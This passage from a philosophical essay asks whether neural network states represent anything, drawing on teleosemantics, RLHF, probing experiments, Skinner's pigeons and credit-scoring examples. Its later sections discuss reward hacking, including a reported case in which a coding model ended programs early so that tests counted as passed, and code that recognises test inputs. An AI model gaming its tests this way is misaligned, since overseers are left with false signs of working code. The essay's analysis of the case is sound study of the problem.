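The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability rises with *w*. Suppose *w* is 0 again, and "Warsaw" gets a reward of 1 and "Kraków" a reward of 0. If the network picks "Warsaw", *w* rises by 0.5, as before. If it picks "Kraków", *w* stays the same. On average, *w* rises by 0.25.

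More generally, if the reward is *u* for "Warsaw" and *v* for "Kraków", the expected change in *w* is *p*(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*). Cross's rule gave the same expression for the rat that learned to eat red things, but there it was the change in the probability itself.

### How far training resembles selection

Learning from reward has the main features of selection. The network gives different answers on different occasions, so there is variation. The answers compete, because one can become more probable only if others become less so. "Warsaw" becomes more common because the network was rewarded for giving it. If Garson and Papineau are right about the rat, this sort of training should create functions too.

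Learning to predict text lacks the variation found in selection. In the first example, the network did not have to answer "Warsaw" for training to make that answer more likely. If it had started out almost certain of "Kraków", the larger error would have produced a larger update. The method resembles tuning a guitar more than breeding dogs. Someone who hears that a string is flat tightens it, without trying several tensions and keeping the best.

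Gradient descent does involve a kind of competition that doesn't occur among rocks on a beach. The pathways in a large network share an error, as the bird's two cues did, so when one pathway corrects part of it, less is left for the others to correct.

It is less clear whether weights persist because of their effects. The network's weight is 0.5 because a calculation showed that a weight higher than the previous one *would* do better, not because 0.5 had already done well. But training repeats the update many times, and later updates tend to change any weight that makes the predictions worse. So the final weights depend partly on the effects they had during training.

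Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection and think it meets the conditions that teleosemanticists set. They think the main difference from evolution is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards a lower loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes create a goal and a contrast between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

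They are right that selection doesn't require random mutation. If some chemical made useful mutations more common, selection could still favour the animals that had them. But if every mutation were useful and no animal outcompeted another, the source of the mutations would explain the animals' traits, and selection would explain very little. So the difference does matter to Garson and Papineau, who base functions on one thing outlasting another. They could say that competition between pathways is enough, or that the products of gradient descent inherit their functions, as they say of the dog that learns to expect food after a bell.

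A network's new states inherit functions from the training method, and this inheritance requires neither variation nor competition. Engineers built the method to make a network's predictions match whatever text it receives. When the text is about Poland, the method has the adapted function of making the network predict "Warsaw", much as a chameleon's skin mechanism has the function of turning the skin yellow on a yellow background. However, these functions come from the engineers' purposes, which already have content.

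On Shea's theory, the question is whether feedback has stabilised an outcome that the network produces robustly. Reward learning easily fits his definition of learning, on which producing an outcome makes a system more disposed to produce it again. Prediction training fits it less well, because the network changes mostly when it predicts the wrong word. But Shea also allows for learning from failure, as in his example of the swimming rats. Both kinds of training can therefore create functions on his theory, and the important question is which outcome the feedback depended on.

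### Likely words and true answers

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's theory to answer this question for language models. Pre-training, the first stage of training, compares the model's prediction with the word that came next in the text, so the model also learns to predict any falsehoods the text contains. Williams concludes that pre-training stabilises likely continuations. These are often true, but their truth makes no difference to how training updates the model.

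Many models then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Reviewers compare pairs of responses and choose the better one, perhaps for being more helpful, honest or harmless. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as rewards for the language model. According to Williams, this process discourages false or inappropriate answers *because* they are false or inappropriate, so giving true and appropriate answers can become one of the model's goals.

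Williams illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move also answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because most people still write "Warsaw".

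However, a reviewer who hasn't heard about the move will also prefer "Warsaw". During training, true answers earned rewards only because reviewers approved of them. By Shea's reasoning about the macaque and its grape, the function of the model's answers seems to be to win approval, or even a high score from the reward model, rather than to be true.

Williams could reply that the reviewers approved of "Warsaw" because Warsaw was the capital, so the truth helped cause the reward. This is a good reply for facts that reviewers know or look up. But where the reviewers shared a mistake, the false answer earned the reward. So human feedback may make truth the standard for some subjects but not others, even within a single model.

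### Representing the world in order to predict text

Even if a pre-trained model's only goal is to produce likely words, its internal states could represent something else. Shea's machine had the goal of reaching its power source, but one of its states represented the machine's position. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that a model that learns from physics textbooks may predict the text better if some of its states track physical facts. Training would then favour those states.

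Williams gives the example of a model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from a representation of a country's real capital and adjust it to produce a likely mistake. But Williams points out that it could instead rely only on which city names tend to occur with which country names, in which case its states would represent patterns in language.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are also optimistic, particularly about models that have learned from human feedback. They compare a language model to people who have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have learned about it from others. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises the two conditions in the 2026 version of their paper. A model's states must carry information about the world through suitable causal connections,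 and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying it. The second condition requires more than the causal link through other speakers that may be enough for a public word to refer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think giving a model senses would solve the problem by itself. They imagine recording everything that people see, hear, feel and do over a lifetime, and training a model to predict the next moment in these recordings. This model would have far richer data than a language model, but would still only learn to continue a sequence that people had produced. Williams's argument would apply to it too, since its training would stabilise likely continuations of experience, just as pre-training stabilises likely continuations of text.

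### Answers that a program can check

Developers also train language models by reinforcement on problems whose answers a program can check. For an arithmetic problem, the program may compare the model's answer with a stored one. The reward then does not depend on a reviewer's opinion of each response, but a mistake in the stored answers would have the same effect as a mistake that all the reviewers shared.

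When training involves running the code a model writes, the rewards depend partly on facts that are independent of anyone's opinion. Suppose a model writes code to remove the first item from a list, and the code crashes whenever the list is empty. Training may then favour an internal state that occurs when a list could be empty and makes the model add a check. The state led to rewards because some lists really were empty when the code ran. By Shea's method, it therefore represents something about the list, not just how programmers usually write.

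However, tests cover only some of the cases that matter. Code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results will pass without solving the problem, so the outcome that training stabilises may be passing the tests rather than solving the problem. Better tests can separate the two outcomes, but only where code that solves the problem and code that only passes the original tests return different results.

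Tools can also connect a model with the present state of the world. Williams's argument is about text-only models, but Williams mentions a system that acts in a web browser as an intermediate case. If a model learns to look up capitals in an official register, its answer can change soon after the capital does. Training may still have made agreement with the register, rather than with the facts, the standard. The table shows whether answering "Warsaw" just after the capital moves would be a success, depending on which outcome training has stabilised.

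| Outcome that training has stabilised | Is "Warsaw" a success just after the move? |
|---|---|
| Producing the likeliest next word | Yes |
| Naming the real capital | No |
| Winning reviewers' approval | Yes, until they hear the news |
| Matching a stored answer | Yes, until someone corrects it |
| Matching an official register | Yes, until the register lists Kraków |

### Evidence that networks use their internal states

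Researchers can often train a second network, called a *probe*, to read facts about the input from a model's internal states. This shows that the states carry information, but not that the model uses it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish carrying information from using it, and add that a state can carry useful information in a form that is hard to use. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process those signals much further before it can easily use that information.

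To show that a network uses a state, researchers change the state and see whether the output changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes of its internal states nevertheless classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. When Li and colleagues edited these states to match a different position, the network predicted moves that suited the new position.

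Williams describes an experiment about capitals that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick published in 2024. When a language model answered a question about the capital of Poland, one processing step added a set of numbers to its internal state. Without this step, the model would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same numbers while the model was processing other countries. This often moved it towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China, but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

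The model therefore seems to use some relation between countries and cities, but this could be the relation between a country and its capital or between names that often occur together. To find out which, Williams suggests that researchers adjust the model's states to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the patterns in text more closely, and see which change helps the model more. The test works only where the two differ. "Australia", for instance, may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Helping would mean making predictions more probable for a pre-trained model, and making answers more accurate for a model trained on human feedback.

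Chen and colleagues came close to this test in 2023. They found directions in two models' internal states that corresponded to latitude and longitude, and pushed the states for particular cities away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at saying which country each city was in. Pushing the states towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams notes that the researchers measured how many answers were true, although both models had learned only to predict text. The researchers also didn't test whether changing how well the states fitted patterns in the text had a larger or smaller effect.

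Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found internal states in a language model that are linked to emotion concepts. Rhee reports that these states occur across contexts and that changing them affects the model's behaviour. Rhee takes this as evidence that the model uses patterns in how people express emotion, but not that it feels anything. We would need something like Williams's test to tell whether one of these states represents anger or only the way angry people write.

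### Different histories behind similar behaviour

If training history fixes content, networks that behave alike might still differ in what they represent. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, studied whether such networks differ internally. The main experiment used 20 pairs of small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each pair started with identical weights. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 updates, with the same images in the same order.

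Mutlu counted a pair of networks as matched if both were at least 97 per cent accurate and their accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen pairs met this standard. Mutlu then compared their internal states at two layers, measuring how far the same images produced similar states in both networks. The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139, where 0 means perfect agreement, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for roughly 3 per cent of the test images.

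More training did not remove the difference. In a separate experiment, five pairs trained on all ten digits for 50,000 updates and still had an average score of 0.190, although their accuracy differed by an average of only 0.18 percentage points. A difference also remained when both early stages used all ten digits and one of them rotated the images by 90 degrees.

Mutlu does not claim that the difference is permanent or that large networks would show it. The networks were very small, the images all came from one collection, and the result relies on a single measure of similarity. A useful further test would compare pairs of networks that learned the digits in the same order but saw the images in a different sequence. If these pairs differed as much, the score would reflect any small difference in training, and task order would not be especially important.

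Two networks' internal states can differ without differing in content. Mutlu trained new classifiers on the states of both networks in each pair. With 500 labelled examples of each digit, the classifiers for the two networks were almost equally accurate. The states may therefore carry the same information in different arrangements, much as "7" and "VII" stand for the same number.

Theories of content could differ about these networks, depending on how much of a network's past is supposed to matter. One network may have developed a state that separated fours from other low digits before it had seen a nine. If the state's first use fixed its content, it might represent something different from its counterpart in the other network. But on Godfrey-Smith's view only the recent past matters, so the two states would have the same content, because the networks had the same training throughout the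 final stage. On Shea's theory, the states would probably also have the same content, as long as they helped both networks label the same digits.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that similarity between the internal states of different models doesn't settle what any of those states represents. They are responding to researchers who found that models' internal states become more alike as the models grow, and who suggest that the models are converging on a single picture of reality. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger models produce more accidental similarities, and that many of the reported similarities disappeared when they corrected for this.

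Mutlu's results might seem to support historical theories of content, because the networks' pasts left traces that their accuracy didn't reveal. But these traces are differences in how the networks work now, so an ahistorical theory can take account of them too. To separate the two sorts of theory, we would need networks with identical weights and different histories, such as a trained network and one that got the same weights by chance. They would behave identically, so no experiment on them could settle the matter, just as no test could distinguish Swampman from Davidson. (An ordinary copy of a trained network is different, because its weights come from the ones that training produced.)

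### Whether selection presupposes content

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that theories like Millikan's cannot explain how anything first comes to represent. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't require representation. But teleosemantics applies only to a state that some other part of the system already uses to guide what it does, and Wu thinks such use is part of what we need to explain. If we explain it by an earlier mechanism that used its states in the same way, we have to explain that mechanism too. Wu finds a similar difficulty in Dretske's account of learning, because a system can recruit an indicator only if it already has a suitable structure.

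Shea's machine is a good test of this objection. Before it first recharges, its wheels already respond to the state that sets where it will stop, but only as a doorbell responds to a button. Once recharging has fixed the state's value, the state comes to represent where the power source is. We can describe every step of this process in terms of numbers, movement and electricity.

Gradient descent can start from even less. A new network has random weights, so its later layers respond to its earlier ones, but not in any useful way. Training can produce a state that carries information about Poland's capital together with the later connections that use it, so neither has to exist first.

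Wu anticipates an answer like this and replies that describing physical states doesn't explain why they count as representations. But here Wu is demanding something different. Teleosemanticists hold that representing something *consists* in having the right sort of history and use, and this claim isn't circular, though Wu may reject it.

Wu also requires that a system's own organisation be able to register when one of its states is wrong, which is close to Bickhard's requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors. A rat's reward system is part of the rat, whereas a separate program normally calculates a network's loss, and the trained network runs without that program. By Wu's standard, many of a network's mistakes may not count as misrepresentations. But Millikan and Papineau don't accept this standard even for animals. On their theories, a frog that swallows a plastic bead has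 made a mistake whether or not it notices.

Wu doubts that language models represent anything in this demanding sense. If they did, Wu would expect them to follow the content of a problem even when familiar patterns of words suggest a different answer. This test is reasonable and resembles Williams's. But the studies of language models that Wu cites as evidence of failure date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

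The objection does limit what we can learn from language models about the origin of content. People wrote most of the text used in pre-training, and reviewers could judge the model's answers only because they understood them. If a model's states get their content this way, they depend on the content of human thoughts. That isn't circular as long as something else explains how those thoughts got their content. But it makes language models a poor example of how content could arise where there was none before, and Shea's much simpler machine is a better one.

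## When designers' intentions and training history disagree

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and engineers build the models for a purpose. On Shea's theory, design and learning can each give a system a task function. The two usually agree, because engineers choose training they expect to produce the result they want. But training sometimes produces a different result, and we then have to decide whether the system's states are correct when they serve the engineers' purpose or when they fit what the training rewarded.

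### What makes something a fuel gauge

Suppose a new car leaves the factory with a broken wire behind its fuel gauge. The needle has always pointed to "empty", so it has never carried any information about the fuel. It is still a fuel gauge, and it is wrong whenever there is petrol in the tank. The makers meant the needle to show how full the tank is, and drivers read it that way, which seems to be enough to give it this meaning.

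Even a working gauge depends on people for its meaning. Its needle indicates the petrol level, but also the position of a float in the tank and the current in a wire. If a farmer moved the gauge from the car to a water tank, the needle would show the water level, although nothing inside the gauge had changed.

Dretske says that people *assign* functions like these. According to *The Nature of Consciousness*, he distinguishes gauges from symbols, such as those in a code, which have no power of their own to represent anything. A gauge is causally connected to what it indicates, and people only give it the function of indicating that. He contrasts both with natural systems, whose indicator functions don't come from people. For example, the state that makes a bird avoid monarch butterflies got its function from learning.

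Millikan connects the two kinds of function. On her theory, a gauge can inherit its function from its maker's purpose in three steps:

1. The mechanisms that form people's intentions evolved because they helped to bring about what people intended.
2. When an engineer intends to make something that shows the fuel level, her intention therefore has the function of bringing such a thing about.
3. She makes the gauge to carry out this intention, so the gauge has the derived function of showing the fuel level.

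Even the first fuel gauge ever made had the function of showing the fuel level, because its designer intended it to, whether or not it ever worked. Later gauges can also have a direct function, because manufacturers copied earlier ones that did show the fuel level.

But a purpose can give something meaning without explaining anything it does. Some people walk across fields with a forked stick, believing it will twitch above underground water. If their intentions are enough to give it meaning, a twitch means there is water below. This seems right about what the twitch means to the person holding the stick, but the stick doesn't twitch because of any connection with water.

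### Borrowed content

Content that depends on someone's intentions is borrowed, because intentions already have content. The needle on a fuel gauge means that the tank is empty only because people can think about petrol and tanks. An engineer's intentions can explain what the gauge means, but not how the engineer became able to think about petrol. Philosophers call content that isn't borrowed in this way *original*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of original content would be circular if the functions it relied on depended on anyone's intentions.

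Millikan's account of the gauge avoids this circle by explaining the engineer's intentions through natural selection. Some philosophers go further and say that human thoughts have borrowed content too, since natural selection made brains much as engineers make gauges. The comparison is fair in one respect, because brains and gauges both get their functions from something outside them. But natural selection has no thoughts, so it had no content for the engineer's thoughts to borrow.

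Borrowed content can still be true or false in the ordinary way. It differs from other content because people can change it by changing their minds, as the farmer did with the gauge. An ornithologist can't change what a bird's state represents by deciding to treat it as a sign of something else.

### The case for training history

Engineers usually know what they want a neural network to do, but they don't design the internal states that let it do so. Landau and Keren give the example of a network that learns to classify images from raw pixels. Its early layers may come to detect edges, while later layers respond to parts of objects. Training produces these states. The engineers may not know they exist, and it is hard to see how anyone could assign a function to a state they have never thought of.

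The engineers might intend each part of the network to do whatever helps the network classify images. But this general intention doesn't distinguish a state that detects edges from one that detects wheels. What each state detects depends on what it did during training, so we have to look at the training history.

Although people choose a network's objective and data, its content need not be borrowed from their intentions, because an intention can cause something without determining what it represents. Suppose an engineer accidentally reverses the sign of a reward, so that her program rewards what she wanted to discourage and the network learns to do it. Her intention explains why she trained a network at all, but the rewards the program actually gave explain what the network learned. If the same program had come about by accident, the network would have learned the same thing.

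Training therefore avoids the circle if the feedback depends on facts that don't involve anyone's thoughts, such as whether a machine has reached its power source. Dretske similarly thought that an artefact could acquire original content by learning, though it couldn't have such content when it was first made. But if human reviewers provide the feedback, a network's content may still be partly borrowed from their beliefs.

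### Skinner's pigeons

During the Second World War, Skinner tried to use pigeons to guide missiles. *Pigeons in a Pelican* (Skinner, 1960) describes tests at the University of Minnesota in the spring of 1940. A jacket held the pigeon still except for its head and neck, and its head movements controlled the motors of a hoist that could carry the bird towards a target.

Skinner's team later built an apparatus that could train four birds at once. According to MIT Technology Review, a lens projected an image of the target onto a translucent plate in front of each bird, and grain dropped onto the plate as the bird pecked at the right spot. When the image moved, the bird moved its head to keep pecking at the centre. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Project Pigeon (Orcon)* explains that in a missile, pecks at the image of a ship would steer the missile towards the ship. The armed forces never used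 the system in the war, so we can ask only hypothetically what would have counted as a mistake.

Suppose a trained pigeon has an internal state, P, that occurs when the pigeon sees the target and makes it peck there. If Skinner's purpose determines P's content, P represents that a ship lies in that direction. If the training determines it, P represents something closer to the bird. On Dretske's theory, P came to control pecking because it indicated the image of the target, so P represents that the image is there. On Shea's theory, the pecking has the function of getting grain, so P probably represents that pecking there will bring grain.

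These contents can come apart in flight. Suppose the missile carries a feeder that is meant to drop grain when the bird pecks at the target. The enemy may have put out a wooden decoy that looks like a ship, and the feeder may be empty:

| What happens in flight | A ship lies that way | The target's image is there | Pecking there will bring grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ship, working feeder | true | true | true |
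| Real ship, empty feeder | true | true | false |
| Wooden decoy, working feeder | false | true | true |

On Shea's theory, the bird is wrong when the feeder is empty, even though the missile hits the ship. A decoy makes the missile miss, but the bird still gets its grain. Smithsonian Magazine's *B.F. Skinner's Pigeon-Guided Rocket* notes that the birds had no way out and would have died with the target. Hitting a ship could therefore never have rewarded a pigeon or helped keep it alive, so only the designers' purpose could make hitting ships a goal of the system.

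The conflict is easier to resolve if we separate the bird's state, P, from the signal that its pecks send to the steering mechanism. Skinner gave that signal its job, so it means that a ship lies in a certain direction. P guides the bird's movements, and would guide them in the same way even if someone disconnected the missile and used the pecks to control a fairground game. The signal would then mean something else, like the needle of the gauge on the water tank, but P would still mean what it did before.

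Millikan might object that Skinner's purpose also affects P. Skinner made the grain depend on images of ships because he wanted birds that could find ships, so P might inherit the function of steering missiles towards them. P would then have one function from Skinner and another from conditioning. Her theory allows this, since a bee's mistaken dance also has two conflicting functions. But once we know when the grain fell, Skinner's purpose doesn't help to explain why this bird pecks where it does.

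The designers' safeguards against error don't determine what counts as an error either. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a three-pigeon version in which at least two birds had to peck at the same image to steer the bomb. If two birds chose a decoy and the third chose a real ship, the system would ignore the only bird whose signal was true.

### What a credit score means

Designers' intentions more plausibly determine what an AI system's outputs mean, which is mostly what its users want to know. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which tells a bank that a customer, Lucie, is a high-risk borrower. They argue that to find out why the output means this, we have to look at the network's history and its relation to its surroundings rather than at its calculations.

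Cappelen and Dever adapt Kripke's account of names, which starts with someone naming a person and relies on later speakers' intentions to continue that use. SmartCredit has no such intentions and has never pointed at anything. But its programmers trained it on old cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", scoring its answers by how well they matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training *anchors* the output to the property of being high risk.

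The proposal doesn't settle whether intentions or history determine what an output represents. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who goes through thousands of old loans and labels the people who defaulted as high risk. She mistakenly gives the same label to three people, A, B and C, who repaid their loans. If the output represents the property Pat intended the label to indicate, it represents being high risk, but if it represents a property that everyone with the label shares, it represents something like *being high risk or being A, B or C*.

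Pat's intention gives the better answer, but a theory based on history can also allow for a few mistakes. Millikan's theory, for example, requires only that a representation has matched the world often enough. A systematic mistake would be harder for such a theory to ignore. If Pat were prejudiced against one district and labelled everyone who lived there as high risk, training would reward the network for rejecting people from that district, whether or not they were likely to repay. A reliable borrower from the district could still complain that the bank had falsely called her high risk. Her complaint makes sense because the bank uses the output to make a claim about risk, even if the network's internal states represent only where she lives.

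Intentions may also be too general to fix a precise content. Networks like SmartCredit produce probabilities, which programmers can score in different ways. Cappelen and Dever compare two common methods. Suppose a customer is high risk, but SmartCredit puts the probability of this at only 0.01. If it had put the probability at 0.001, the penalty would rise by less than 2 per cent under the *Brier score*, from 1.96 to just under 2, but by 50 per cent under the *log-loss score*, from 2 to 3. The log-loss score therefore does more to discourage extreme mistakes. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the two methods might anchor the output to slightly different properties, even if the programmers wanted the same thing in both cases.

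They propose to settle such questions by choosing the account of content that would give the most knowledge to people interpreting the output. This is a sensible aim for a credit score, which exists to inform people. But the proposal makes content depend on what interpreters know and need to know, so it can't explain original content.

Cappelen and Dever also use teleosemantics to explain how an output can be about Lucie, and this explanation requires the system to have a purpose. They list three possible sources of that purpose without choosing among them: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of the people and the system taken together.

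### When the goal changes

In another of their imaginary examples, that choice determines whether a network has made an error. A bank trains a network to predict which borrowers will default, and later retrains it to reduce the amount of money the bank loses. The new version makes more mistakes about who will default, but the mistakes cost less. Suppose it approves a loan of £500 and the borrower never repays it. The approval was an error if it means that the borrower will not default, but correct if it means only that there will be no *costly* default.

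The programmer then lets the network learn from the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, but she no longer knows which features of an application the network responds to. Cappelen and Dever think we would leave something out if we said that approval now means the loan will be good for the bank. If a human adviser told the bank he looked for loans that would be good for it, he would be describing his goal, not the features he used to achieve it.

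We can't tell what a network's internal states represent from its goal, whether that goal comes from the designers or from the rewards. The states might represent a borrower's income or the current interest rate, and the network might use them to pursue either the designers' goal or the rewarded one.

Cappelen and Dever also imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training. It might become better than doctors at finding cancer, start detecting a more useful category than cancer, or drift towards some unimportant feature of the blood. They suspect there may be no answer to whether its outputs are still about cancer until people decide how to use them. This is plausible for a word the detector prints for a doctor, but a later decision by doctors could hardly determine what was already guiding the detector.

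### Passing the tests without solving the problem

In 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported a conflict between what designers wanted and what training rewarded. They were training a language model to write code and rewarded it when the code passed a set of tests. Because of a bug, the model could end the program before all the tests had run and still receive credit for passing. It learned to do this without solving the problem.

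Suppose, for illustration, that the model has an internal state, H, that occurs when ending the program early will count as a pass, and makes the model write the command that ends it. The researchers wanted code that solved the problem. If their purpose gave H its function, H might represent that the command belongs in a working solution. If the training gave H its function, H represents that ending the program now will count as a pass. The two views disagree about when H is in error:

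| Source of H's function | Function | H while the bug remains | H just after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' purpose | Helping to solve the problem | false | false |
| The training history | Helping to pass the tests | true | false |

The training history gives the better account of H. It explains why the model ends the program early when the bug makes this worthwhile, and why H would mislead the model once the engineers fixed the bug. If H represented that the command belonged in a working solution, it would have been false every time it earned a reward, and we would have to explain why training strengthened it anyway.

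Training can go wrong even if the rewards set the standard, and we can say so without saying that H is false. The researchers gave the tests the job of indicating whether the code worked, so a pass falsely indicated that it did. The training also failed to do what the researchers used it for. Addiction is similar. Nicotine produces a misleading reward signal, but the smoker's learned state can still correctly represent that there are cigarettes in the packet.

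The code is a different case because the model produces it for someone else to use. If a programmer asks for a solution, a program that stops immediately isn't one, regardless of what training rewarded. So the code can fail the programmer's purpose even though the state that produced it was accurate.

### Ways to combine the two

One compromise is to let designers' intentions determine the function of the whole system and training determine the functions of its parts. This suits the pigeon in the missile, because Skinner's purpose explains what the missile was for and the grain explains the functions of the bird's states. It works less well for H, because we usually work out a part's function from what it contributes to the whole. If the model's only function were to solve the problem, H would contribute nothing to that function, and we couldn't explain why H was there. Training must therefore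 have also given the whole model the function of passing the tests.

Shea's theory allows one system to have several task functions. The model could have the designed function of solving problems and the learned function of passing tests. It may usually use the same states for both. Where the two functions conflict, we can ask which outcome a given state helped to produce during training.

We could also divide the cases by who or what uses a state. Suppose engineers discover H and connect it to a warning light on their screen. The light's assigned function is to warn them that the model is about to take a shortcut. Inside the model, H still guides the writing of code, so it still represents that ending the program will count as a pass. The engineers have given H a second use without changing the first. Dividing cases by user is better than dividing the whole from its parts, because people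 can assign a job to a part, and training can shape what the whole system does.

Another compromise compares the relation between designers and training to that between evolution and learning. Evolution produced conditioning because it helped animals to survive, but conditioning can also teach an animal to press a lever that stimulates its own brain. Engineers use training because they expect it to produce useful models, but it can also teach a model to avoid the work. In both cases, the resulting state has a different function from the process that produced it.

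The comparison is helpful, but the two relationships differ. Conditioning has its function because it succeeded many times in the past, whereas a new training method can have its designer's purpose before it has ever worked. Evolution also produces learning mechanisms without a goal, so the functions it gives them don't derive from anyone's earlier thoughts.

Designers can also check the results, discard the models that take shortcuts and copy the ones that solve problems. Their choices then become part of the history that explains why the later models exist. As in dog breeding, this selection could give the later models the function of solving problems. But the designers' choices matter here only through the models they keep. If they can't tell a hidden shortcut from a real solution, they will keep models that use either, and so will select for whatever looks to them like a solution.
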